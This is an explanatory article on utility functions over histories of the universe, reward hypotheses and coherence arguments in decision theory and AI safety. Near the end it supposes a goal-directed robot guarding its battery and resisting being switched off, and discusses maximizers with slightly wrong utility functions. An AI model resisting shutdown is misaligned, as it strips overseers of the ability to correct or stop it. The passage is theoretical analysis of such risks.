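# Utility functions over whole histories of the universe

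## States, histories and utility functions

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, and an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. An outcome can be as small as a sum of money won at cards or as large as everything that happens in the world from start to finish. A utility function over whole histories of the universe ranks outcomes of the larger kind. The idea is used in economics, game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical rewards. It also appears in arguments about how very capable agents would behave. Many of those arguments depend on whether the agent ranks entire histories or only the states it can bring about.

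A state is a complete description of the world, or of a model of it, at one moment. A history, also called a "trajectory", "universe-trajectory" or "universe-history", is a complete sequence of states over time. Some authors also include the agent's actions in the sequence. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) builds a history out of steps that each consist of a state, an action and the next state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses the agent's observations in place of states.

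### A lamp at three moments

A lamp that is either on or off at each of three moments has two states and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 histories, from off-off-off to on-on-on. One agent might care only about the final state, and assign a utility of 1 to every history that ends with the lamp on and 0 to the rest. Another might assign each history a utility equal to the number of moments the lamp is on. A third might follow the rule that the lamp must stay on once it is on, and assign 1 to every history that obeys the rule and 0 to the rest.

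| History | Final state | Moments on | Once on, never off again |
|---|---|---|---|
| off-off-off | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| off-off-on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| off-on-off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| off-on-on | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| on-off-off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| on-off-on | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| on-on-off | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| on-on-on | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The histories off-on-on and on-off-on both end with the lamp on and have it on at two moments, so the final-state agent and the counting agent are indifferent between them. The rule-following agent prefers off-on-on, because in on-off-on the lamp goes out after being on. The histories off-off-off and on-on-off both end with the lamp off, so the final-state agent is again indifferent. The counting agent prefers on-on-off by two points to none, while the rule-following agent prefers off-off-off, because a lamp that never comes on can't go out.

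The final-state agent has a final-state preference, which ranks histories only by the state in which each one ends. The counting agent and the rule-following agent have path-dependent preferences, which can also depend on what happens along the way. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate the difference with sports. In chess or tennis only the final result matters, while in gymnastics or diving the judges score the whole performance. Points awarded moment by moment can add up to the counting agent's total of lit moments, but no such points can represent the rule-following agent's preference.

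Very few possible preferences depend only on the final state. If ties are allowed, there are 545,835 ways to rank eight histories. Only three of these rankings depend on the final state alone: the agent wants the lamp on at the end, wants it off at the end, or does not mind.

### Policies and lotteries

An agent influences which history occurs only through its actions, and the outcomes of those actions often depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for each possible history up to that point.

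Suppose the lamp starts off, and between moments the agent may press a switch that flips the lamp with probability 0.8. One policy is to press the switch if the lamp is off and leave it alone if the lamp is on. This policy leads to off-on-on with probability 0.8, to off-off-on with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and to off-off-off with probability 0.04. Decision theorists call such an assignment of probabilities to outcomes a lottery.

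The expected number of lit moments is 0.8 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 1.76. The lamp is on at the end with probability 0.96, and the rule "once on, never off again" is certain to hold. If the agent never presses the switch, the history is certain to be off-off-off, which scores 0 for the final state, 0 for lit moments and 1 for the rule. The final-state agent and the counting agent therefore have good reason to press, but the rule-following agent has no reason to, because it scores 1 either way.

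Bowling and colleagues stress that a goal, in this picture, ranks histories without reference to the environment. The environment limits which histories can occur, and the policy and environment together determine a lottery over them, so comparing policies means comparing the resulting lotteries.

A policy takes the history so far as input, not just the present state, because the best next action can depend on the past. Suppose an agent wants the lamp to finish as it began, and the lamp is lit at the second moment. Whether the agent should now switch it off depends on whether the lamp was lit at the first moment, which can't be determined from its present state.

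### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A ranking of histories alone does not determine which lottery to choose. The counting agent ranks on-on-on above off-on-on, and off-on-on above off-off-off. Suppose it can have either off-on-on for certain or a fair coin toss between on-on-on and off-off-off. At one point per lit moment, the certain history is worth 2 and the coin toss is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent declines the toss. If the points are squared, the three histories are worth 9, 4 and 0. The ranking is the same, but the coin toss is now worth 4.5 on average and the certain history 4, so the agent accepts the toss. The numbers must therefore represent how strongly the agent prefers one history to another, and for that the agent needs preferences over lotteries.

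In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such numbers exist. They placed four conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
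- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion.

Completeness is a strong assumption, because indifference is itself a judgement. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference at all, as someone might who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare. They also note that independence made early readers doubt the whole result. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh present the case for independence using a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets C whatever it chose, and if it lands tails, the agent gets A or B according to its choice. Imagine that the coin has already landed but is still covered. The choice only matters if the coin shows tails, so the agent should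 choose whichever of A and B it already preferred. The chance of getting C gives it no reason to change that preference.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents them, in the sense that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that yields history $h_i$ with probability $p_i$, the utility is

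$$u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\,u(h_i),$$

where the sum on the left is only notation for the lottery. The function is unique except for its unit and its zero point: one may multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add the same constant to all of them, without changing any preference.

The proof constructs the utility function by assigning utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a *p* exists. The counting agent is indifferent between off-on-on and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of on-on-on and a one-third chance of off-off-off, so off-on-on has utility 2/3. The resulting utilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 are the table's counts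 divided by three, and they express the same preferences as the counts.

Agents can meet all four conditions and still rank the same options differently, without any of them making a mistake. Suppose each of the three lamp agents can choose between off-off-on for certain and a fair coin toss between on-on-on and off-off-off. The final-state agent prefers the certain history, which has an expected utility of 1, against 0.5 for the toss. The counting agent prefers the toss, which has an expected utility of 1.5, against 1 for the certain history. The rule-following agent is indifferent, because every history on offer obeys the rule.

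The theorem does not specify what an outcome is. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, restates it for an arbitrary set of outcomes, so the outcomes can be states or histories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that the theorem covers all finite histories "without any additional assumptions", though infinite histories require another axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied preferences to entire plays of a game. Game theorists often look only at the final position because many games end and the final position decides who has won. Treating outcomes as states is therefore an assumption about the agent that does not follow from the theorem's four conditions.

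When the outcomes are histories, the theorem also treats each history as a separate item. None of the four conditions links the utility of off-on-on to that of off-on-off, even though the two histories are identical for the first two moments. Any pattern in the utilities must come from the agent's goal or from further axioms.

### States and histories, near and far

Whether an agent ranks states or histories is independent of whether it cares about the near or the far future, and all four combinations occur. Discussions of advanced agents often conflate these two distinctions.

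| | Near future | Far future |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state preference | The lamp is on one minute from now | There are as many paperclips as possible at midnight on 1 January 2050 |
| Path-dependent preference | The agent tells no lie during the next minute | A forest stands without a break until 2100, rather than being felled and replanted in time |

The preference about lying concerns the path taken, and it is over in sixty seconds. In the forum post *consequentialism and corrigibility*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives similar everyday examples, such as a person who likes to hold their fork in their left hand. That is a preference in the ordinary sense, but a ranking of states of the world at some later date cannot express it.

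The confusion is easy to fall into because the standard example of an agent that ranks states is one with a distant target. Byrnes describes a preference over future states as one that judges a course of action by the state of the world after it is finished, most typically long after. But he also compares two agents that both rank states and differ only in how far ahead they look. An agent that acts optimally for the state of the world in ten years would look to an observer as if it were pursuing some goal, even if the observer couldn't tell which. An agent that acts optimally for the state of the world in five seconds would look much less like that, especially if it drew a new set of preferences every five seconds.

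Whether a preference is about states or histories depends on what the state includes, because a state can contain a record of the past. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagines a world with a logbook that lists every event as it happens. In that world, a preference about the path becomes a preference about what the book contains at the end. Similarly, if the lamp has a counter that goes up by one at every lit moment, and the state includes both the lamp and the counter, then the final state contains the number of lit moments. The counting agent is then a final-state agent.

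Byrnes replies that if the agent can tamper with the logbook, it will, and the book will no longer reliably record what happened. If the book is perfect, he finds it more helpful to say that the agent has preferences over histories and to treat the book as a detail of its design. He also concedes a more radical version of the point. The laws of physics are reversible in time, so the exact state of the world at a given date determines everything that led up to it, and ranking states at that date amounts to ranking the histories up to it. Byrnes regards this as a technicality, because a preference for telling the truth now would become a hopelessly complicated condition on the arrangement of atoms decades later. He is right for anyone who has to write a goal down, but the equivalence does make "this agent cares only about states" an empty description until someone specifies what a state includes.

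How finely one divides time matters too. In the same commenter's example, someone planning a school day may treat the history lesson as a single state to arrive at, while someone planning the lesson treats it as a sequence with its own beginning and end.

### Too many histories to list

The table for the lamp has eight rows, but a world with 10 possible states that runs for 100 steps has 10<sup>100</sup> histories. A machine that had written down a billion billion utilities every second since the Big Bang would have fewer than 10<sup>36</sup> of them by now. In the same 10-state world, a final-state preference takes 10 numbers, one for each state, and a table of points for each state at each step takes 1,000. A world with 10 states is tiny, since even a panel of four lamps has 16.

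So no physical agent can store a utility function over histories as a list. The function has to be a rule that computes a number for any given history, as "count the lit moments" does. Even when the rule is short, finding the policy that does best by it can be infeasible. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective for a learning agent. It reports that arbitrary functions from histories to real numbers capture intuitive kinds of objective but are generally intractable to optimize.

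People who write about advanced agents still use the notion because it can express any goal, including the paperclips in 2050, the unbroken forest and the minute without lies. It also lets them reason about an agent before anyone knows what the agent will want. The notion is so general, however, that if there is no limit on which function the agent may have, any behaviour maximizes some function.

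## When a ranking of histories reduces to a sum of rewards

Nobody can write down utilities for 10<sup>100</sup> histories, but a rule that scores each step and adds up the scores is short and easy to apply. Reinforcement learning depends on such rules. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues tried to settle, is that every goal and purpose comes down to maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the scalar signal is a single number, the reward.

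The hypothesis holds only under certain conditions, and the lamp example shows one of them. If it held unconditionally, general utility functions over histories would be unnecessary.

### The discounted sum

The usual form of the sum is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

The steps are numbered by $t$, and $T$ is the last one. At step $t$, the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. $G$ is the discounted total for one history, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected $G$.

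The agent that counts lit moments fits this form with a reward of 1 for "on", 0 for "off" and $\gamma = 1$. The discount factor is part of the goal, because at $\gamma = 0.9$ on-off-off is worth 1 and off-off-on is worth 0.81, so the agent prefers early light to late light. The final-state agent also fits, provided the reward can differ from step to step, with a reward of 1 if the lamp is on at the last moment and 0 at every earlier moment.

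A reward that depends only on the latest step is a Markov reward. It lets the agent plan backwards, using a method called dynamic programming. The agent works out the best action for each state at the last step, then uses the values of those states to find the best actions at the step before, and so on to the start. In the world with 10 states and 100 steps, an agent with two possible actions needs about 20,000 multiplications and never has to look at a complete history.

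### A rule that no sum can express

The rule "once on, never off again" does not fit. Write 0 for off and 1 for on, and let the reward be completely different at each moment: $f_1$ at the first, $f_2$ at the second and $f_3$ at the third. Any discount is already inside these functions. Then

$$u(000) + u(011) = [f_1(0)+f_2(0)+f_3(0)] + [f_1(0)+f_2(1)+f_3(1)],$$

$$u(010) + u(001) = [f_1(0)+f_2(1)+f_3(0)] + [f_1(0)+f_2(0)+f_3(1)].$$

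Both lines contain the same six terms, so their totals are equal whatever the functions are. But under the rule, 000 and 011 each score 1, for a total of 2, while 010 scores 0 and 001 scores 1, for a total of 1.

Choosing different units for the utilities doesn't turn them into a sum of rewards. Suppose one fair coin toss gives 000 or 011, and another gives 010 or 001. In both, the lamp is certain to be off at the first moment and has an even chance of being on at each of the other two. The expected sum of rewards depends only on these moment-by-moment chances, so it is the same for both tosses. But the rule-following agent prefers the first toss, which never breaks the rule, to the second, which breaks it half the time.

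The lamp is one example of a wider problem. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues divided an agent's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and looked for a Markov reward under which every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the result that in any finite environment, some division has no such reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that some of the counterexamples distinguish between policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. Those policies produce the same histories, so an agent that ranks histories has no reason to prefer one to the other. This objection doesn't apply to the lamp rule, which does distinguish between histories.

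### One bit of memory

There is a simple way to turn any utility function over histories into a sum. Let the reward for each step be the change in utility that the step brings about:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $h \cdot t$ is the same history with step $t$ added at the end. When the rewards are added up, everything cancels except the final utility and a constant. For the lamp rule, the reward is 0 until the lamp first goes out, −1 at that moment and 0 ever after. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward hypothesis holds trivially if rewards like this are allowed. The difficulty is that such a reward can depend on the entire history, and computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

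The lamp rule needs only one bit of that memory, added to the state to record whether the lamp has ever been switched off. The bit starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 if the lamp goes from on to off. The only reward is 1 at the last moment if the bit is still 0.

| History | Bit at each moment | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

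These totals match the rule, as do the totals for the four histories that begin with the lamp on. The earlier proof no longer applies because 000 and 010 now end in different states, even though the lamp is off at the end of both.

The final reward and the penalty of 1 at the moment of the offence differ by a constant, so they express the same preference. The penalty has the practical advantage of arriving at once. But early rewards are easy to get wrong. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, tries to beat the previous day's time. If the runner is pleased by every improvement but doesn't mind slipping back, the best plan is to slip back and improve again forever. The added rewards are safe if each one is the new level minus the old one, so that slipping back loses as much reward as the improvement gained.

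One bit of memory doubles the number of states, from two to four, and *k* bits multiply it by 2<sup>*k*</sup>. Some rules need only a small, fixed amount of memory. For example, "the lamp goes out at most five times" needs a counter with seven values, however long the lamp burns. Other rules need more memory the longer the history is. Suppose the lamp must spend the second half of its time repeating the on-off pattern of the first half. After 20 moments there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible patterns, and the memory needs a different state for each. If a rule treats every history differently, the memory has to hold the entire history, and planning backwards saves no work.

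Abel and Ho compare languages for stating goals and list temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. Temporal logic is a notation for conditions such as "always" and "until", and programmers often turn its formulas into small machines that track what has happened and give rewards accordingly. Planning backwards still works with these machines, of which the lamp's memory bit is a very small example.

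### The fifth axiom

To the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which leave the utilities of overlapping histories unconnected, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth that links them. They call it temporal γ-indifference. For any step $t$ and any lotteries $A$ and $B$ over what follows, the agent must be indifferent between these two mixtures:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A.$$

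Here $t \cdot A$ means that step $t$ happens first and $A$ follows. The discount $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can be different for different steps. The axiom is easier to read in terms of utilities, where it becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

So putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them, but it can't create or reverse a difference. When $\gamma(t) = 1$, each mixture is a fair coin toss between $A$ and $B$, and the agent does not care which of the two has the extra step at the front.

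The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ for which

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

with the empty history worth 0. Applying this equation one step at a time produces the discounted sum. The reward is unique except for its unit. The discount isn't a separate choice by the programmer either, because the preferences determine it.

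The lamp rule violates the fifth axiom. The agent is indifferent between the histories off-off and on-on because both obey the rule. Adding a moment with the lamp on to the start of each gives on-off-off, which breaks the rule, and on-on-on, which obeys it. The agent is no longer indifferent, and no value of $\gamma$ can produce that change.

Much more ordinary preferences also violate the fifth axiom. Someone might like soup and stew equally but not want the same dish twice in a day. Considering dinner alone, they are indifferent, but after soup for lunch they prefer stew, and after stew they prefer soup. Bowling and colleagues find the same violation in an abstract case from Abel's earlier paper, where an agent has to choose a different action in each of two states. Wanting variety is not irrational, so the axiom is hard to defend as a requirement of reason. It is better understood as a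 test of whether the state contains everything the agent cares about. If the state at dinner includes what the person ate for lunch, their preferences no longer violate the axiom.

Memory cannot repair every failure. Some goals break the original four axioms, usually because they concern an average over possible histories and not anything that happens in one of them. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximizes the average of one reward while keeping the average of a second reward from falling below zero. A taxi firm that wants fast trips within an average energy budget has a goal of this type. Suppose that three of the possible histories pay as follows:

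| History | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

A fair toss between RL and RR gives an average first reward of 0.5 and an average second reward of 0. This meets the constraint and LL for certain does not, so the agent prefers the toss. Mixing each option half and half with RR changes the averages to 0.25 and 0.5 for the toss, and to 0.5 and 0 for LL. Both mixtures meet the constraint, but the one with LL has the higher first reward, so the agent's preference reverses, which violates independence.

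Giving an agent memory solves only part of the problem posed by aversion to risk. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a further 0 or 1. It wants a high average total but subtracts a penalty for variance. If it always takes the 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always picks the opposite of what it received, its total is certain to be 1. The second policy is better whenever the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but it requires the agent to remember what it received first. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and fix it by enlarging the state. A reward can then pick out the right policy here, but the penalty also violates independence, which no amount of memory can fix. At 3 per unit of variance, the agent would refuse a free coin toss for 2 or nothing,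 because the toss scores 1 − 3 = −2. Independence requires it to accept, since it prefers 2 to nothing.

### Discounts that depend on the state and action

Requiring a single fixed discount further restricts which rankings a sum of rewards can represent. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that include a jump, and none of them looks unreasonable. But if the three paths are the only states, no reward function with a fixed discount below 1 reproduces all these utilities. At a discount of 0.9, rewards chosen to fit the agent's best course of action give two of the walks that stay on one path values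 of −30 and −20, which reverses their order.

Pitis starts from seven axioms. Four are versions of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Of the other three, the important one here is dynamic consistency: the agent ranks its plans for the future in the same way just before an action as just after it, while the outcome is still uncertain. From this Pitis derives

$$U(s, a, \Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\,[U(s', \Pi)].$$

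The left side is the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\Pi$. On the right, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states $s'$. In the proof, the agent has one utility function before the action and another after it, both for the same set of plans. By dynamic consistency, they represent the same preferences over lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that two such functions can differ only in their unit and zero point. The change of unit is the discount $\Gamma(s,a)$, and the change of zero point is the reward $R(s,a)$.

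The argument doesn't require the change of unit to be the same for every state and action, or to be less than 1. Pitis allows the discount to exceed 1 at some steps, provided that later rewards eventually fade. Bowling and colleagues also let the discount vary, but keep it between 0 and 1. A discount of 0 is useful for marking the end of a game, after which nothing counts.

A fixed discount is still good enough for an agent that can find the best policy. Pitis proves that for any fixed discount below 1, exactly one reward function gives the best policy its true utility and also ranks it first. That reward function can put the other policies in the wrong order, so an agent that has to choose among them may pick a worse one.

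Pitis has a more basic objection to ranking histories. A history shows what happened but not what might have happened. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets no one, should the trip rank as a safe arrival or as reckless driving? Pitis avoids the problem by ranking pairs of a starting state and a policy, for which a crash is still possible. The objection has less force when an agent compares policies by their lotteries over histories, because those lotteries include the possible crashes. It matters more when someone has to judge a single history after the fact.

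### The smallest memory that will do

To find how much memory a preference needs, Pitis suggests merging two histories if they end in the same state and the agent would rank every future policy the same way after both. The merged groups serve as the new states. In a world that never ends, there can be uncountably many groups even if the original world has only a few states.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) develops this idea for problems with a last step. In its economic setting, a person consumes something in each period, and their tastes can depend on what they have consumed before. Haskell replaces the plain sum with two functions, both of which can depend on the history. One combines a set of uncertain future utilities into a single number, and the other combines that number with the value of present consumption. Six axioms and a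 technical condition on the available plans guarantee that preferences have this form.

Haskell then merges two histories when they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- The person is indifferent between them under every plan for the future.
- They still belong together after any further step that is the same for both.

The last condition allows the memory to be updated at each step without going back to the full record. Haskell proves that any other memory able to reproduce the same utilities step by step must make at least the same distinctions, so this memory is the coarsest that works.

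The same kind of merging reduces the lamp's eight histories to four groups, according to whether the lamp is on and whether the rule is still unbroken. These are the four states that the memory bit produced. For a person with a habit, the memory can be a running measure of past consumption. For someone who learns as they go, it can be their current set of probabilities. Ordinary discounted expected utility needs no memory. Even the smallest possible memory can be large. For the lamp that must repeat its first 20 moments, merging would still leave about a million groups halfway through.

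### Learning from short clips

This assumes that somebody knows the preferences. In practice, developers often try to learn them by showing people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which is better. The clips are short because people can't take in whole histories, let alone lotteries over them. The usual method assumes that a person adds up the rewards within each clip and tends to choose the clip with the higher total.

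Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use an example to show what is wrong with that assumption. A robot on a grid is looking for treasure, and each step has a reward of −1. Clip A has a total reward of −1 and clip B a total of −2, so by the usual method everyone should choose A. But A takes the robot to the left. Someone who thinks the left side is a dead end will choose B, while someone who thinks the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will choose A. Both people want the same thing and differ only in what they think will happen next.

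Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by what they call its bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T).$$

The sum covers the rewards inside the clip. $V(s_T)$ is the person's estimate of how well things will go from the clip's last state onwards, and it may be quite wrong. Suppose the person who believes in the dead end expects 9 further steps after clip A and 4 after clip B. A then scores −10 and B scores −6, so B ranks higher. If the other person expects 2 further steps after A and 4 after B, the scores are −3 and −6, so A ranks higher.

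Their theorem rests on two axioms. The reward-representation axiom is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over lotteries of complete, infinite histories. The alignment axiom connects those preferences to clips. It requires the person to have some fixed picture of how events continue, which turns each clip into a lottery of complete histories that begin with that clip. The person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the first clip's lottery to the second's. In this picture, the starting point must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

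If both axioms hold, some reward function $r$ and some estimate $V$ together account for all the person's choices between clips. In any such pair, $r$ alone represents the person's preferences over complete histories. The mistaken beliefs end up in $V$, so we can read the person's goal from $r$.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated people on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but only one believed it could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. It took roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the two estimates of the future are then equal and cancel out. The simulated people chose according to the model the method assumes, so the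 experiment shows that the method can work, but not that real people choose this way.

The reward-representation axiom also excludes the lamp case by assumption. If someone holds the rule "once on, never off again", no reward function over "on" and "off" represents their preferences. When they see a clip in which the lamp is off and then comes on, they can't tell whether the rule has been broken, because the lamp may have been on before the clip began. Their choice will depend on a guess about the past as well as a forecast of the future, but $V$ represents only the forecast. To learn this rule from clips, a developer would have to show the memory bit on screen, and so would need to know beforehand what the person wants remembered.

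## The pizza buyer and the twitching robot: what behaviour reveals about preferences

A person who compares clips is trying to make a preference known, but often an observer must infer what an agent wants from its behaviour alone. AI safety researchers have argued since 2018 about how far that inference can go. Some hold that a capable agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility, because any other agent would visibly waste things it values. Others answer that if the utility function covers whole histories, no behaviour counts as waste.

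### A cent for every swap

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a restaurant customer who pays a cent to exchange an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to exchange pineapple for mushroom, and a third to exchange mushroom for onion. The customer ends up with the original pizza and three cents less. A hundred rounds would cost $3. In Byrnes's retelling in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the third swap is back to pineapple, so the customer loops between two pizzas and loses two cents a round, but the problem is the same.

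Economists call this a money pump. The customer's preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function can represent them. Pineapple would need a higher number than onion, mushroom a higher number than pineapple, and onion a higher number than mushroom.

The cents only count as a loss if the customer has a use for money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes this explicit in a version with apples, pears and quinces. The buyer prefers any fruit to nothing, and money buys fruit, so a buyer who pays to trade in a circle gives up fruit for nothing.

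Money pumps are the best-known coherence arguments. These arguments are meant to show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy if no utility function can represent its preferences. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. The forum post *there are no coherence theorems* denies that anyone has proved a theorem that shows this. Much of the dispute concerns completeness, the first of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions.

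A diner might prefer a large pizza to a small one but have no preference between soup and either pizza. This differs from indifference, because being indifferent between soup and each pizza would mean being indifferent between the two pizzas. If the diner swaps the large pizza for soup and then the soup for the small pizza, they end up worse off. They can avoid this by remembering what they have given up and refusing anything worse, without ever forming a preference between soup and pizza.

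One commenter on *there are no coherence theorems* still finds completeness reasonable, and challenges the author to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system that lacks it. The diner example shows only that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid this particular loss, which doesn't meet that challenge.

### The same swaps as entertainment

Byrnes then supposes instead that the customer doesn't care about pizza at all and simply enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen and back. This customer pays three cents for three trips, which is cheap entertainment.

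The swaps and payments are the same as before, and the evening ends with an onion pizza on the table in either reading. The first reading assumes that the customer has a final-state preference, about which pizza they end up with. In the second, the customer values what happens during the evening.

Another possible reading is that the customer wants pineapple at seven o'clock, mushroom at eight and onion at nine, and so pays for every change and gets the right pizza each time. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back where they started with less money, but this is not a money pump, because they wanted to be in Paris for a while.

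An observer could try to tell the two customers apart by putting all three pizzas on a trolley beside the table, so that nobody has to walk. The customer with circular tastes should keep paying, and the one who likes to see the waiter run should stop. Each test like this rules out some explanations, but no series of tests rules out all of them, because a customer might also enjoy swapping from a trolley, or might want to see the waiter run only on evenings when there is no trolley.

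### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made the point fully general in a forum post of 2018. Take any policy $\pi$ whatever, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every policy $\pi$ maximizes some utility function over histories. Suppose the agent scores 1 at each step if it takes the action that $\pi$ picks given $h$, and 0 otherwise, where $h$ is everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. The agent's utility is the sum of these scores over all steps. An agent that follows $\pi$ scores 1 at every step, and any departure from $\pi$ loses at least one point.

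Shah applies this to a robot that only twitches and whose movements a random number generator controls. Suppose it can twitch left (L) or right (R) at each of three moments, and the generator's numbers, fixed before the start, will produce L, R, R. The construction gives each possible sequence one point for every position where it matches L, R, R.

| Sequence of twitches | Total utility |
|---|---|
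| LRR | 3 |
| LLR, LRL, RRR | 2 |
| LLL, RLR, RRL | 1 |
| RLL | 0 |

The robot produces LRR and gets the highest possible score. If the generator rolled real dice, no sequence would be fixed in advance, but a different utility function would fit the robot's behaviour. Grace points out that the robot could be indifferent between all outcomes, in which case all its actions are equally good.

A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to guard its battery and collect spare parts, and it might resist being switched off. Shah's robot has no such reason. If it breaks down at the second moment, the utility function that fits its behaviour awards a point for breaking down at exactly that moment, so its score is already perfect and more batteries can't improve it. Nothing inside the robot calculates utility, either, since it consists of a generator and some motors.

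Shah was responding to the argument that a very intelligent agent is dangerous unless its designers get its utility function exactly right. The first premise is that people can't expect to spot a mistake that a much more intelligent agent has missed, so such an agent will look coherent to them, and therefore like a maximizer of expected utility. The second is that a maximizer is dangerous if its utility function is even slightly wrong.

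The twitching robot is a maximizer too, and it threatens nobody. A utility function over histories can also be slightly wrong without being dangerous. Suppose a function assigns 1 to all acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, except that it mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. At worst, this mistake leads to a sore toe. The usual warnings concern functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, and these are a small, special subset of slightly wrong functions.

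Shah later added that if the argument for danger works at all, it should also work in a universe without chance, where the agent can predict everything perfectly. That universe has no lotteries to compare, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions require only that the agent rank outcomes without cycles. It would be very strange if anyone could deduce a catastrophe from that requirement.

People fear goal-directed behaviour. Shah leaves the term informal, and Grace takes him to mean roughly that an agent acts similarly across situations and accumulates resources, rather than just flailing about to produce one exact sequence of movements. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, summarizes his argument: all behaviour maximizes some utility function, and some behaviour isn't goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed.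 The reply accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

### When disobedience pays

A commenter on Shah's post noticed a technical flaw in the construction, which assumes that the agent's actions don't affect how long the run lasts.

Suppose that obeying the policy at the first step ends the run, while disobeying it keeps the run going for nine more steps, during which the agent can obey. An agent that obeys at the first step gets a total of 1. An agent that disobeys once and then obeys gets 0 for the first step and 9 for the rest. The function that was meant to make the policy look optimal therefore gives a higher total for breaking it.

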